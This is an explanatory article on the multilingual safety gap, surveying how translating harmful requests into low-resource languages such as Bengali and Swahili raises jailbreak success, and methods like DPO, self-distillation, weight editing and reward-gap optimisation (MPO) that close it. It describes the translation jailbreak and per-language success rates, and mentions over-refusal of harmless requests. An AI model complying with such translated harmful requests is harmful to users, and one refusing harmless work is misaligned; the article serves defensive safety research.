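# Closing the multilingual safety gap in language models: reward-gap training, representation consistency and weight edits

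## What is the multilingual safety gap, and what can be changed to close it?

The multilingual safety gap is the difference in how reliably a language model refuses the same harmful requests in different languages. For example, in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT in four languages how to hide self-harm from other people. It refused in English and Chinese but gave unsafe answers in Thai and Swahili.

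The multilingual safety gap arises because models learn dozens of languages but are taught to refuse harmful requests mostly in English. They pick up the languages during pretraining, by learning to predict text from a huge crawl of the web, and learn to refuse in a later, much smaller round of safety training. A refusal learned from English examples may not carry over when the same request is made in Bengali. A Bengali speaker may therefore get dangerous advice without trying to bypass the safety training, and an attacker needs only to paste a request into Google Translate.

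Researchers usually rank languages by how much web text is written in them. Deng and colleagues used shares of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages on which most models train. A high-resource language makes up more than 1% of the archive, a medium-resource language between 0.1% and 1%, and a low-resource language less than 0.1%. Marx and Dunaiski (2026) put Swahili at 0.0095% in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*. A low-resource language can still have many speakers. Bengali, for example, has 285 million native speakers, according to Deng and colleagues.

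Three groups documented the gap in 2023. Yong and colleagues translated harmful English prompts into low-resource languages and reported a 79% success rate against GPT-4, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), cites this result as early evidence of the gap. Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.63% in English to 28.25% in Bengali. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) used a different set of 2,800 prompts per language and found a rise from 1.0% in English to 37.4% in Bengali.

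### How large the gap is

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that get an unsafe answer. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured it in *MPO* on three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They used Google Translate to translate 100 English prompts about safety, then gave them to each model without any other attempt to bypass its safeguards.

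| ASR (%) | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 | 22 | 15 | 50 | 55 | 57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 9 | 4 | 14 | 24 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 9 | 20 | 21 | 69 | 98 |

Each percentage point is a single prompt, so the difference between 9% and 13% in English means little, while the jump from 9% to 57% is far too large to be noise. The amount of web text in a language only roughly predicts where it ranks by attack success. Arabic and Korean are both medium-resource languages, yet attacks on Llama succeeded 15 times in Arabic and 50 times in Korean. Zhao and colleagues also found that attacks tend to succeed in languages where a model barely favours the safe response over the unsafe one, and they based their training method on this finding.

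A good part of the 98% ASR for Qwen in Swahili probably comes from the model's inability to follow the language, rather than from it understanding dangerous requests and complying. Zhao and colleagues count an irrelevant answer as a successful attack because it isn't a proper refusal, and they report that Qwen2.5 often produces text unrelated to the question in Bengali and Swahili. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored from 1 to 10, the same model gets 7.77 in English and 2.37 in Swahili. Deng and colleagues class irrelevant answers as "invalid" and exclude them from the unsafe rate, so an ASR for Swahili can mean different things in different papers.

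Some test sets recur throughout this literature:

- MultiJail, from Deng and colleagues, has 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine other languages, from Chinese to Javanese.
- AdvBench-X is a hand-translated version of AdvBench, a list of about 500 harmful instructions in English.
- PKU-SafeRLHF is an English collection of safety questions, each with a better and a worse response. Zhao and colleagues drew their 100 prompts from it, and it serves more often as training material than as a test.

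Results for newer models are more mixed. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, reran MultiJail on 13 models and compared the average unsafe rate in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese with the average in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The difference was within half a point of zero for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It was 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, even though Lee and colleagues write that every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stays within one point. It was 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma-2-9B they found a difference of only 0.7 points, whereas Zhao and colleagues, on the same prompts, measured 2.5% in English and 20.3% in Bengali. Including Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese in the comparison group explains part of this discrepancy, and differences in how the two teams judged answers may explain the rest.

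In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) produced versions of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, another standard English test, in 60 languages. They counted an attack as successful only if the model complied unsafely. Olmo-3.1-32B's ASR rose from 0% on the English originals to 13.7% on the translated versions, while Qwen3.5-27B's stayed at about half a percent on both. Llama-3.3-70B's was higher in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%), so a model's safety score in English does not determine whether it will be more or less safe in other languages. GPT-OSS-20B's ASR was 0.4% or less in both English and translation, but the model also refused 32% of the harmless requests that Neuwinger and colleagues had built to resemble the harmful ones. A model can lower its ASR by refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones, which is called over-refusal.

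A single harmful prompt translated into another language now seldom gets a harmful answer from a commercial model. Marx and Dunaiski tried MultiJail prompts in four African languages on seven models, and only DeepSeek's gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any of the languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), an audit that draws partly on their work, reaches the same conclusion for African languages, but notes that conversations over several turns still get harmful answers about as often as they do in English. The remaining gap for single translated prompts is mostly in open-weight models, though far from all of them have it. Most remedies require access to the weights, so outside researchers can try them only on open-weight models.

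### What there is to change inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The vector after a given layer is called the token's hidden state at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

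If an English request for a poison recipe and its Swahili translation produce similar hidden states (the model's internal representations of the text) in the middle layers, the later layers receive similar input, and a model trained to refuse the English request might also refuse the Swahili one. English safety training may not affect the response to the Swahili request if the two states are far apart. Several methods in this field rest on some version of this idea.

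Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of parallel attention heads (32 per layer in Llama-3.1-8B). Each head computes how relevant every earlier token is to the current one, then brings over a mix of their content, weighted by relevance. One head might link a pronoun to a name, while another tracks the language of the text. The feed-forward block processes each token separately and consists of neurons (14,336 per layer in Llama-3.1-8B). Each neuron computes a single number, its activity, from the hidden state, then adds its own fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the hidden state.

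This model's roughly eight billion weights are the numbers that determine how all these parts behave. They stay the same from one conversation to the next, whereas the model computes hidden states and neuron activities anew for every input. One can intervene on either the weights or the hidden states. A change to the weights is permanent and is kept in every copy of the model, while a change to the hidden states must be made again each time the model runs.

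### How training changes the weights

The simplest safety training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts $x$ with model answers $y$, here harmful requests with good refusals, and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that each token of the answer becomes more probable given the tokens before it. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

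where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to a token. SFT shows a model what to write. It contains no example of what to avoid.

Preference training adds that. A preference pair is one prompt with a preferred response $y_w$ (the safe one) and a dispreferred response $y_l$ (the unsafe one). Earlier methods trained a separate reward model on such pairs to score responses, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, does away with the separate reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the language model from before the training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and treats the rise in a response's probability relative to that copy as the response's reward:

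$$r(x,y) = \beta \left[\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x) \,\right]$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the scale, and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of choices between two options, then says that $y_w$ wins with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The $Z$ terms cancel in the subtraction. What remains, with each difference of logarithms written as the logarithm of a ratio, is the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs in the training set:

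$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training makes the safe response ten times as probable as it was and the unsafe response a tenth as probable, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket is about 0.46 and the loss falls to about 0.49. The DPO loss therefore falls as the model widens the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, relative to the gap in the frozen copy.

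The formula has no term for language, so a Swahili pair counts as much as an English one, and a clumsy machine translation counts as much as a good one. The loss also doesn't specify how large the distance should be in Swahili to make the model as safe as it is in English.

### Four places to intervene

Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and sorted the remedies by whether they adapt the data, the training objective or the model's internals. This scheme is sensible for methods that alter a model, but it has no separate group for measures that don't, so it needs a fourth.

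**Ordinary training on new safety data.** The direct approach is to write or translate safety examples in the languages where the model is weak, then run ordinary SFT or DPO on them. In 2023, Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT generate multilingual safety examples and then fine-tuned it on them. Neuwinger and colleagues made the largest recent attempt, with a training corpus covering 44 languages. SFT followed by DPO cut Llama-3.1-8B's ASR on their multilingual HarmBench prompts from 15.9% to 2.0%, while over-refusal rose only slightly, from 4.5% to 5.3%. The approach can therefore work, at least on this model and these tests, but here it required a lot of data and lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.0% to 68.5%.

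**A new training objective.** Other methods still train the model by gradient steps but change the objective. They use an anchor language in which the model already refuses well, usually English, as the standard for each target language, where they aim to improve safety. Zhao and colleagues train the model until the margin between safe and unsafe responses in the target language matches the margin in English. Multi-Lingual Consistency, a method by Bu and colleagues, pushes the hidden states for translations of the same prompt to point in the same direction. Lemofouet and colleagues report that it needs no example responses in the target languages, which matters a good deal for languages that have none.

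One way to close the gap is to edit the model's weights directly, which may be enough if safety behaviour sits in a small, identifiable part of the model. Sparse Weight Editing, by Liang and colleagues, computes the edit in closed form, without gradient training. Soteria, by Banerjee and colleagues, looks for the attention heads that produce harmful output in each language and changes only those. Shin and Hwang identify the layers that carry safety features in a well-protected model and transplant them whole into a model that is good at a low-resource language. All three methods depend on safety behaviour being localised, and whether it is remains an empirical question.

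**Inference-time interventions** act while the model runs and leave its weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues told ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the user's language, and unsafe answers to non-English prompts fell by 42%. Guard models also belong in this category. SEALGuard is a separate classifier that screens prompts in Southeast Asian languages. Lemofouet and colleagues classify it as data adaptation because its makers' main effort went into collecting regional prompts, but it doesn't change the chat model's weights.

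The label "training-free" causes some confusion because it covers both methods that change a model's weights and methods that don't. Lemofouet and colleagues apply it to Shin and Hwang's layer transplant, which runs no gradient steps on the finished model but does change its weights, as Sparse Weight Editing does. An instruction to think in English is also training-free, and it changes no weights. If a developer publishes edited weights, everyone who downloads them gets the edit, including any damage to the model's other abilities. An instruction or a guard model protects users only where the operator has installed it, and anyone who runs the open weights on their own machine can leave it out.

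## Why not simply repeat safety training on translated data?

The obvious way to close the multilingual safety gap is to translate English safety data into each weak language and train on it. Zhao and colleagues built a small data set of this kind to compare with their own method. They took 100 harmful English prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, had the model write a refusal to each one, and paired the refusal with the unsafe answer already in the collection. They then used Google Translate to translate the pairs into six other languages, which gave 700 preference pairs.

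Those 700 pairs did a lot of good. Llama-3.1-8B's average ASR on MultiJail fell from 32% to 22% with SFT, to 15% with DPO and to 11% with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). ORPO needs no frozen copy of the model, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

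where $p_\theta$ is the response's average probability per token and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term makes the safe answer more probable, as SFT does, and the second raises its odds relative to the unsafe answer.

### Where translated data falls short

The gains are uneven. SFT and DPO left Llama's ASR in Swahili roughly unchanged, and no standard method lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average ASR of 38% by more than five percentage points.

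Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, saw a similar pattern with better data. They took prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali from XSafety, the professionally translated set by Wang and colleagues, and had GPT-4o write a safe and an unsafe answer to each in the same language. DPO on these pairs cut Llama-3-8B's ASR on MultiJail from 14% to 2% in Bengali. In languages not in the training data, ASR fell from 39% to 7% for Javanese but only from 70% to 53% for Swahili. ORPO lowered it further in Javanese, to 1%, but raised it to 77% in Swahili. On average ORPO did worse than both SFT and DPO, so its lead in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues doesn't make it the best choice in general.

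Training can also damage the model. On MMMLU, a multilingual multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama-3-8B scored 48.2% before training, 41.5% after DPO and 17.7% after SFT. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the SFT model had probably stopped giving usable answers to many of the questions. Qwen-3-8B lost only five points with SFT and none with DPO.

Machine translation into low-resource languages causes some of the trouble, because it produces awkward sentences and errors that the model then learns. In one test, Zhao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B translate the preference data, then trained the same model on it using DPO plus a term for imitating the safe answer. ASR fell from 15% to 2% in English but rose from 50% to 80% in Bengali and from 38% to 81% in Swahili. The translated data were still useful, since training with their own objective on pairs from the same source brought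 the average down to 6%.

More data doesn't reliably help either. Zhao and colleagues found that every method gained less as they added pairs, and that the standard methods eventually got worse. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project that translated preference data with a very large language model, because ordinary translation software garbles code, formulas and web addresses. The project then filtered the translations for quality, and training on 40,000 filtered samples matched or beat training on 200,000 unfiltered ones. But filtering requires a way to judge the translations, which is easier to find for Hindi than for Javanese.

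Even a fluent translation can lose the harmful intent of a request, and the model then learns to refuse something innocent. Some dangers also never appear in English data. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a model that recommended toxic local products as safe when it answered in Hausa, a West African language. Catching such errors requires preference data from people with local knowledge, and very little of it exists.

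Cost is a fairly weak objection. At GPT-4o's prices, Qin and colleagues put the cost of generating responses for their experiments at $650 for SFT and $1,200 for preference pairs, which a company can afford many times over. Finding people to check the text is harder. XSafety, for example, went through two rounds of professional proofreading after machine translation.

### Does English-only training carry over?

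A developer could skip translation if refusals learned in English carried over to other languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested this on 12 European languages, starting from two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights. Other developers had already removed the models' refusal direction, a direction in the hidden states whose strength affects whether a model refuses. At first, both models complied with most harmful requests, so nearly all of their final safety came from the new training.

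Krasnodębska and colleagues mostly avoided translation noise by generating the data separately in each language. They translated only the instructions and the examples of crimes and writing styles. A set of models then wrote harmful questions in each language, Llama-3.1-70B wrote the refusals, and a copy of that model without safeguards wrote the unsafe answers. Automatic safety classifiers removed pairs that didn't fit. In a manual check of 1,200 pairs, every preferred answer was a proper refusal. However, the dispreferred answer was dangerous in only 57% of the German pairs and 63% of the Latvian ones, compared with 96% of the Polish ones.

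They then ran DPO on four mixes of languages. The table gives the average ASR on new questions in the six languages they class as low-resource: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. All six have far more text available than Swahili.

| Training data | Preference pairs | Llama-70B ASR (%) | Llama-8B ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 0 | 68.7 | 59.0 |
| English only | 2,889 | 9.1 | 3.3 |
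| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| All 12, balanced | 34,668 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

Much of the refusal that the 70B model learned in English carried over to other languages, with ASR falling from 69% to 9%, but the effect was uneven. ASR was 2% in Polish, 14% in Slovak and 20% in Slovenian, compared with almost zero in English. The balanced mix had twelve times as many pairs as the English one, so the extra data may account for some of its advantage, but it can't explain all of it. Going from one language to six high-resource ones multiplied the data by six and only lowered ASR to 5%, while then doubling the data by adding the six weaker languages brought ASR below 1%.

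Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the balanced mix did best on both models, but in their own figures for the 8B model it has the highest average ASR of the four mixes. English-only training had a lower average ASR on that model, but it also reduced language consistency, the share of answers in the same language as the prompt. Across the six low-resource languages, consistency fell from 84% before training to just under half afterward, and in Slovak it ended at 23%. An English refusal counts as safe in the ASR, but it's of little use to a Slovak speaker who has asked about self-harm and can't read it. Balanced training didn't prevent this problem, as the 8B model then answered only 22% of French prompts in French. The 70B model nearly always stayed in the right language.

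Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, with the same number of pairs for each. Safety often spread better between closely related languages. After training on Portuguese, ASR was 2% in Spanish and 26% in Latvian. After training on Czech, it was 4% in Polish and 16% in Lithuanian. But there were large exceptions, such as French, where training left ASR at 13% in Italian and only 1% in Slovenian. That model answered just 3% of Slovenian prompts in Slovenian. After training on Italian, the model answered Slovenian prompts mostly in Slovenian, and ASR was 11%. Some of the apparent transfer between languages may therefore be the model switching to a language in which it refuses.

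Repeating the training works very well on a large model when there is good data in every language. Scores on Global MMLU, another multilingual knowledge test, hardly changed, but on a small test of everyday writing tasks, the balanced 70B model's average correctness score in the low-resource languages fell from 4.2 to 3.3 out of 5. The method also needs a model that can write fluent questions and refusals in the target language, and the languages with the widest safety gaps are the least likely to have one.

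### Using the model's own English answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher. The developer can then use the model's English answers to train its behaviour in other languages, without collecting reference answers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models through Self-Distillation from Resource-Rich Languages*, call their version SDRRL. They collect the model's answers to English questions and mix them with reference answers. They then translate the questions and answers into the target language, such as Korean, and discard translations that score too low on an automatic quality measure. The training set includes every combination of question and answer language, so an English question may have a Korean answer,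 or a Korean question an English answer. They also replace some words in the questions with dictionary translations, and add a small amount of human-quality parallel text so that the model doesn't learn the target language entirely from machine translation.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed SDRRL to improve general ability and didn't test safety. In later tests, Zhao and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 12% on Llama-3.1-8B with SDRRL, between the rates for DPO and ORPO. Qin and colleagues found that SDRRL cut Llama-3-8B's average attack success rate from 21% to 13%, but MMMLU accuracy fell from 48% to 34%.

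SDRRL still needs translated answers. Qin and colleagues do without them in a method they call Multilingual Self-Distillation. Suppose the target language is Bengali. The teacher sees a harmful request in Bengali, the English original, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The student starts with the same weights and sees only the Bengali request. One of the two writes an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each token, while the teacher's weights stay fixed:

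$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} w_t \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_S(\cdot \mid x^{\text{tgt}}, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x^{\text{tgt}}, x^{*}, C, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $x^{\text{tgt}}$ is the Bengali request, $x^*$ is the English original and $C$ is the instruction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's distribution $p_S$ is from the teacher's $p_T$. The weight $w_t$ is large where the teacher is confident and the student gives the teacher's most likely token a low probability. Such tokens tend to determine whether the model refuses or complies.

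When the student wrote the training answers, the method cut Llama-3-8B's average attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail from 21% to 2% and left MMMLU accuracy unchanged. ASR in Swahili, which was not a training language, fell from 70% to 4%. Qwen-3-8B's Swahili ASR was still 64% after training on the teacher's answers, although 57 of those points came from unusable text and only 7 from unsafe answers. The method can only extend to other languages what the model already does well in English, and it still needs good translations of the prompts.

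Qin and colleagues also tried giving the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English prompt and the instruction. ASR on Llama-3-8B fell only to 12%, and MMMLU accuracy dropped to 19%, about as low as after SFT. They suspect that the model learns a shortcut from the supplied refusals, which would help explain why SFT damaged the same model so much.

### When another model supplies the answers

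In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a stronger and safer teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, which gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of MultiJail prompts. They fine-tuned three smaller models on its responses to about 28,000 XSafety prompts in ten languages.

All three main students became less safe in the main run. Gemma-2-2B's unsafe rate on MultiJail rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, Qwen3-8B's from 5.7% to 8.3%, and Llama-3-8B's from 12.5% to 13.9%. Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's was within the noise. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion weights, also became less safe. The three main students' accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell by five to eight points.

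Zhang, Liu and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that many of o1-mini's answers were "boundary" responses, which stay harmless while discussing a dangerous subject at some length. An automatic judge put a third of the training data in this category. A student that copies such answers may learn to discuss the subject without learning when to stop. The second is that distillation amplifies the teacher's occasional failures. The third is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task overwrites what a model learned earlier. The students were trained on o1-mini's final text without its reasoning, so they may have lost their own safety training and gained only a superficial imitation of the teacher's.

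Zhang, Liu and colleagues directly tested only the first explanation. When they trained the students on simple refusals alone, the unsafe rate fell to 5.9% for Llama and 4.0% for Qwen, both lower than before any training. Gemma's rate was 12.0%, still more than double its starting point. Mathematics scores stayed low for all three, so the boundary answers were not the main cause of the harm to the students' reasoning.

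The SFT experiment by Qin and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They also trained Llama-3-8B on answers to XSafety prompts, and its ASR on MultiJail fell from 21% to 8%. They told GPT-4o to politely refuse malicious questions, whereas o1-mini answered as it normally would. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different languages and counted unusable answers differently, but it does show that a safe teacher doesn't guarantee safe training data.

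### What a cheaper method would have to achieve

A new method has to beat ORPO trained on 700 machine-translated pairs, because an untrained model is too easy a comparison. It should cope with bad translations or need no answers in the target language, since good answers are scarcest in the languages where the safety gap is widest. It should work in Swahili as well as in Chinese, and preferably in languages it never trained on, because nobody is going to collect safety data for thousands of languages. The model should refuse harmful requests in the user's own language and still answer harmless questions. It should also keep its other abilities; even the 44-language training by Neuwinger and colleagues made the model worse at mathematics.

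## How does reward-gap optimisation work?

Zhao and colleagues introduced Multilingual reward gaP Optimization (MPO) in May 2025. It uses the same 700 machine-translated preference pairs as their DPO and ORPO runs, but has a different objective. MPO measures how strongly the model already favours the safe response in English, then trains it to favour the translated response about as strongly in the other languages. DPO instead keeps widening the gap between the safe and unsafe responses in every pair, with no set limit.

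### The reward gap

Take a harmful prompt $x$ with a safe response $y_w$ and an unsafe response $y_l$. The reward gap is the difference between their average log-probabilities per token:

$$\text{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. The model writes nothing at this stage. It processes two finished responses, and the formula averages the log-probabilities that it gave to their tokens.

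On Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap in English is 1.58, so a typical token of the safe response is about $e^{1.58}$, or 4.9, times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe one. In Arabic the gap is 0.60, a factor of 1.8. In Swahili it is 0.05, a factor of 1.05, so the model barely distinguishes a refusal from a harmful answer.

The division by length comes from *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a preference-training method that needs no frozen copy of the model. Every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability, so totals favour short responses. Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens, a harmful answer has 200, and every token has a probability of 0.5. The totals are about −14 and −139, which suggests a strong preference for the refusal. But the averages per token are identical, so the reward gap is zero. Refusals tend to be shorter than harmful answers, so using totals would distort most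 safety data.

Zhao and colleagues also computed the gap as DPO does, without dividing by length and relative to a reference model. Llama's gap was then larger in Bengali (32.2) than in English (27.0), although the model is far less safe in Bengali. Length explains only part of this. The proper reference would be the version of Llama from just before its preference training, but its developer hasn't released it, so Zhao and colleagues used the raw pretrained model.

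### Does a larger gap mean a safer model?

The case for MPO starts from a correlation between the reward gap and ASR. The table gives the average reward gap on 100 prompts, with the ASR on the same prompts in brackets.

| Reward gap (ASR, %) | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.58 (9) | 0.36 (22) | 0.60 (15) | 0.29 (50) | 0.04 (55) | 0.05 (57) |
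| Gemma-2-9B | 2.32 (0) | 0.69 (9) | 0.76 (4) | 0.44 (14) | 0.42 (24) | 0.41 (26) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.87 (13) | 1.81 (9) | 0.78 (20) | 0.69 (21) | 0.14 (69) | 0.20 (98) |

On Gemma, ranking the languages by reward gap gives the same order as ranking them by safety. On Llama, only Bengali and Swahili swap places, and their gaps are almost equal. Ranking by gap also correctly places Arabic as safer than Chinese on both models, even though Arabic has less web text.

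Qwen is an exception to this pattern. Its reward gap is larger in Swahili than in Bengali, but its ASR is also much higher in Swahili, probably because so many of its Swahili answers are unusable. The reward gap compares only two given responses, so it doesn't measure how likely the model is to write a different kind of response, such as an unusable one.

The gap isn't an absolute measure of safety either, since a value of 0.69 goes with an ASR of 9% for Gemma in Chinese and 21% for Qwen in Korean. Tokenisation also makes it harder to compare languages. Models usually split Bengali text into more tokens than the same text in English, so the same gap per token can mean a larger total gap in Bengali.

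A small gap could also mean that the model is bad at the language. If it can barely distinguish one Swahili text from another, the gap between any two responses will be small, whether or not they concern safety. Measuring the gap between good and bad answers to harmless questions would help separate the two explanations, but Zhao and colleagues report only safety pairs.

The reward gap may also depend on how the responses are worded. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to favour statements of agreement over statements of disagreement, with four fixed wordings of each. The preference calculated from the models' log-probabilities was right every time on the original wordings, but only about 2% of the time on paraphrases. A separate scoring layer on top of the same models' hidden states got the paraphrases right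 every time. Their reward was relative to a frozen copy of the model and had no length normalisation, so it differs from MPO's gap, but both depend on the exact tokens. In MPO's data, the Swahili refusal is a Google translation of the model's English refusal. The model might word its own Swahili refusals quite differently, and the gap on the translation may not carry over to them.

### The training objective

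MPO starts with a frozen copy of the model and computes the English gap, $\text{RG}^d$, for every pair in the training set. The $d$ stands for "dominant language", the anchor. It then computes the gap for the translated pair, $\text{RG}^t$, with the model in training, and minimises the squared difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \left(\beta\, \text{RG}^t - \text{RG}^d\right)^2$$

averaged over all pairs. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss is zero when the target language's gap equals $\text{RG}^d / \beta$, so with $\beta = 1$ the target is the English gap itself. Zhao and colleagues used 1 for Llama and 1.5 for Gemma and Qwen, which means that on Gemma they trained the other languages towards two-thirds of the English gap.

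*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) had already proposed a squared loss on reward differences, which trains a language model to match the differences between a separate reward model's scores. MPO takes its target from the language model's own behaviour in English, so it needs no reward model.

Differentiating the loss shows how hard training pushes on each pair:

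$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_1 = 2\beta \left(\beta\, \text{RG}^t - \text{RG}^d\right) \nabla_\theta \text{RG}^t$$

The bracket works as a weight. When the gap is below its target the bracket is negative, and since training moves against the gradient, the gap grows. The average gaps on Llama, with $\beta = 1$, show the effect:

| | Current gap | Distance below English | Squared loss | Gradient weight |
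|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.96 | −1.96 |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 1.53 | 2.34 | −3.06 |

Training pushes the reward gap for Swahili up about 1.6 times as strongly as the one for Arabic, because the Swahili gap is further from the target. The push weakens as the Swahili gap grows and stops when the gap reaches 1.58.

The real objective works pair by pair, so the averages are only an illustration. If the English gap is 2.5 for a question about explosives and 0.4 for one about tax evasion, those become the targets for the Swahili translations. The model learns to favour refusal in Swahili as strongly as it already does for the same question in English.

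Although Zhao and colleagues write in an appendix that training preserves or even enlarges a gap that is already above its target, their formula implies that training shrinks it, because the bracket turns positive. In DPO, by contrast, the push gets weaker as the model improves on a pair but never changes direction.

A second term protects the model's English:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \left\| h^d - h^d_{\text{ref}} \right\|^2$$

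Here $h^d$ is the hidden state at the last token of the English prompt, and $h^d_{\text{ref}}$ is the same hidden state in the frozen copy. This term grows if training on Swahili pairs changes how the model represents English prompts. The full objective is $\mathcal{L}_1 + \mathcal{L}_2$.

Neither term requires the safe response to become more probable. Suppose the average log-probability per token in Swahili falls from −1.00 to −1.50 for the safe response and from −1.05 to −3.08 for the unsafe one. The gap has grown from 0.05 to the target of 1.58, but both responses are less probable than before, so some other response must have become more probable.

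DPO can fail in this way, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In one of their experiments, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" often made "Yes" much more probable. In another, training Llama-3-8B to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a standard test from 74.4% to 33.4%. The effect was strongest for pairs whose two responses had similar hidden states, and removing those pairs helped more than adding an SFT term to the loss. MPO's pairs each contain a refusal and a harmful answer, which are probably different enough to make displacement less likely.

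The gap is also more informative when training changes the model only a little. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) followed a small Pythia model through DPO training. Early on, the model got better at both ranking the preferred response higher and writing good responses. As its weights moved further from their starting values, its rankings kept improving but its responses got worse. MPO's finite target and short training should both help here. With 700 pairs, a batch size of eight and two passes through the data, training takes fewer than 200 updates.

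### Results

Zhao and colleagues trained three models on 100 prompts in seven languages: English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. They tuned the settings of every competing method too, which makes the comparison fairer than many. On MultiJail, which has no Japanese prompts, Llama-3.1-8B did as follows:

| ASR (%) | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
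|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.6 | 20.3 | 16.8 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 31.91 |
| DPO | 6.3 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 15.9 | 22.9 | 37.1 | 14.65 |
| ORPO | 9.5 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 15.2 | 18.7 | 21.3 | 11.48 |
| MPO | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 12.4 | 10.8 | 5.98 |

MPO's average was roughly half that of its best competitor on the same data. MPO also made a large difference in Swahili, where DPO had made almost none. ORPO did better than MPO in Arabic by about two prompts out of 315.

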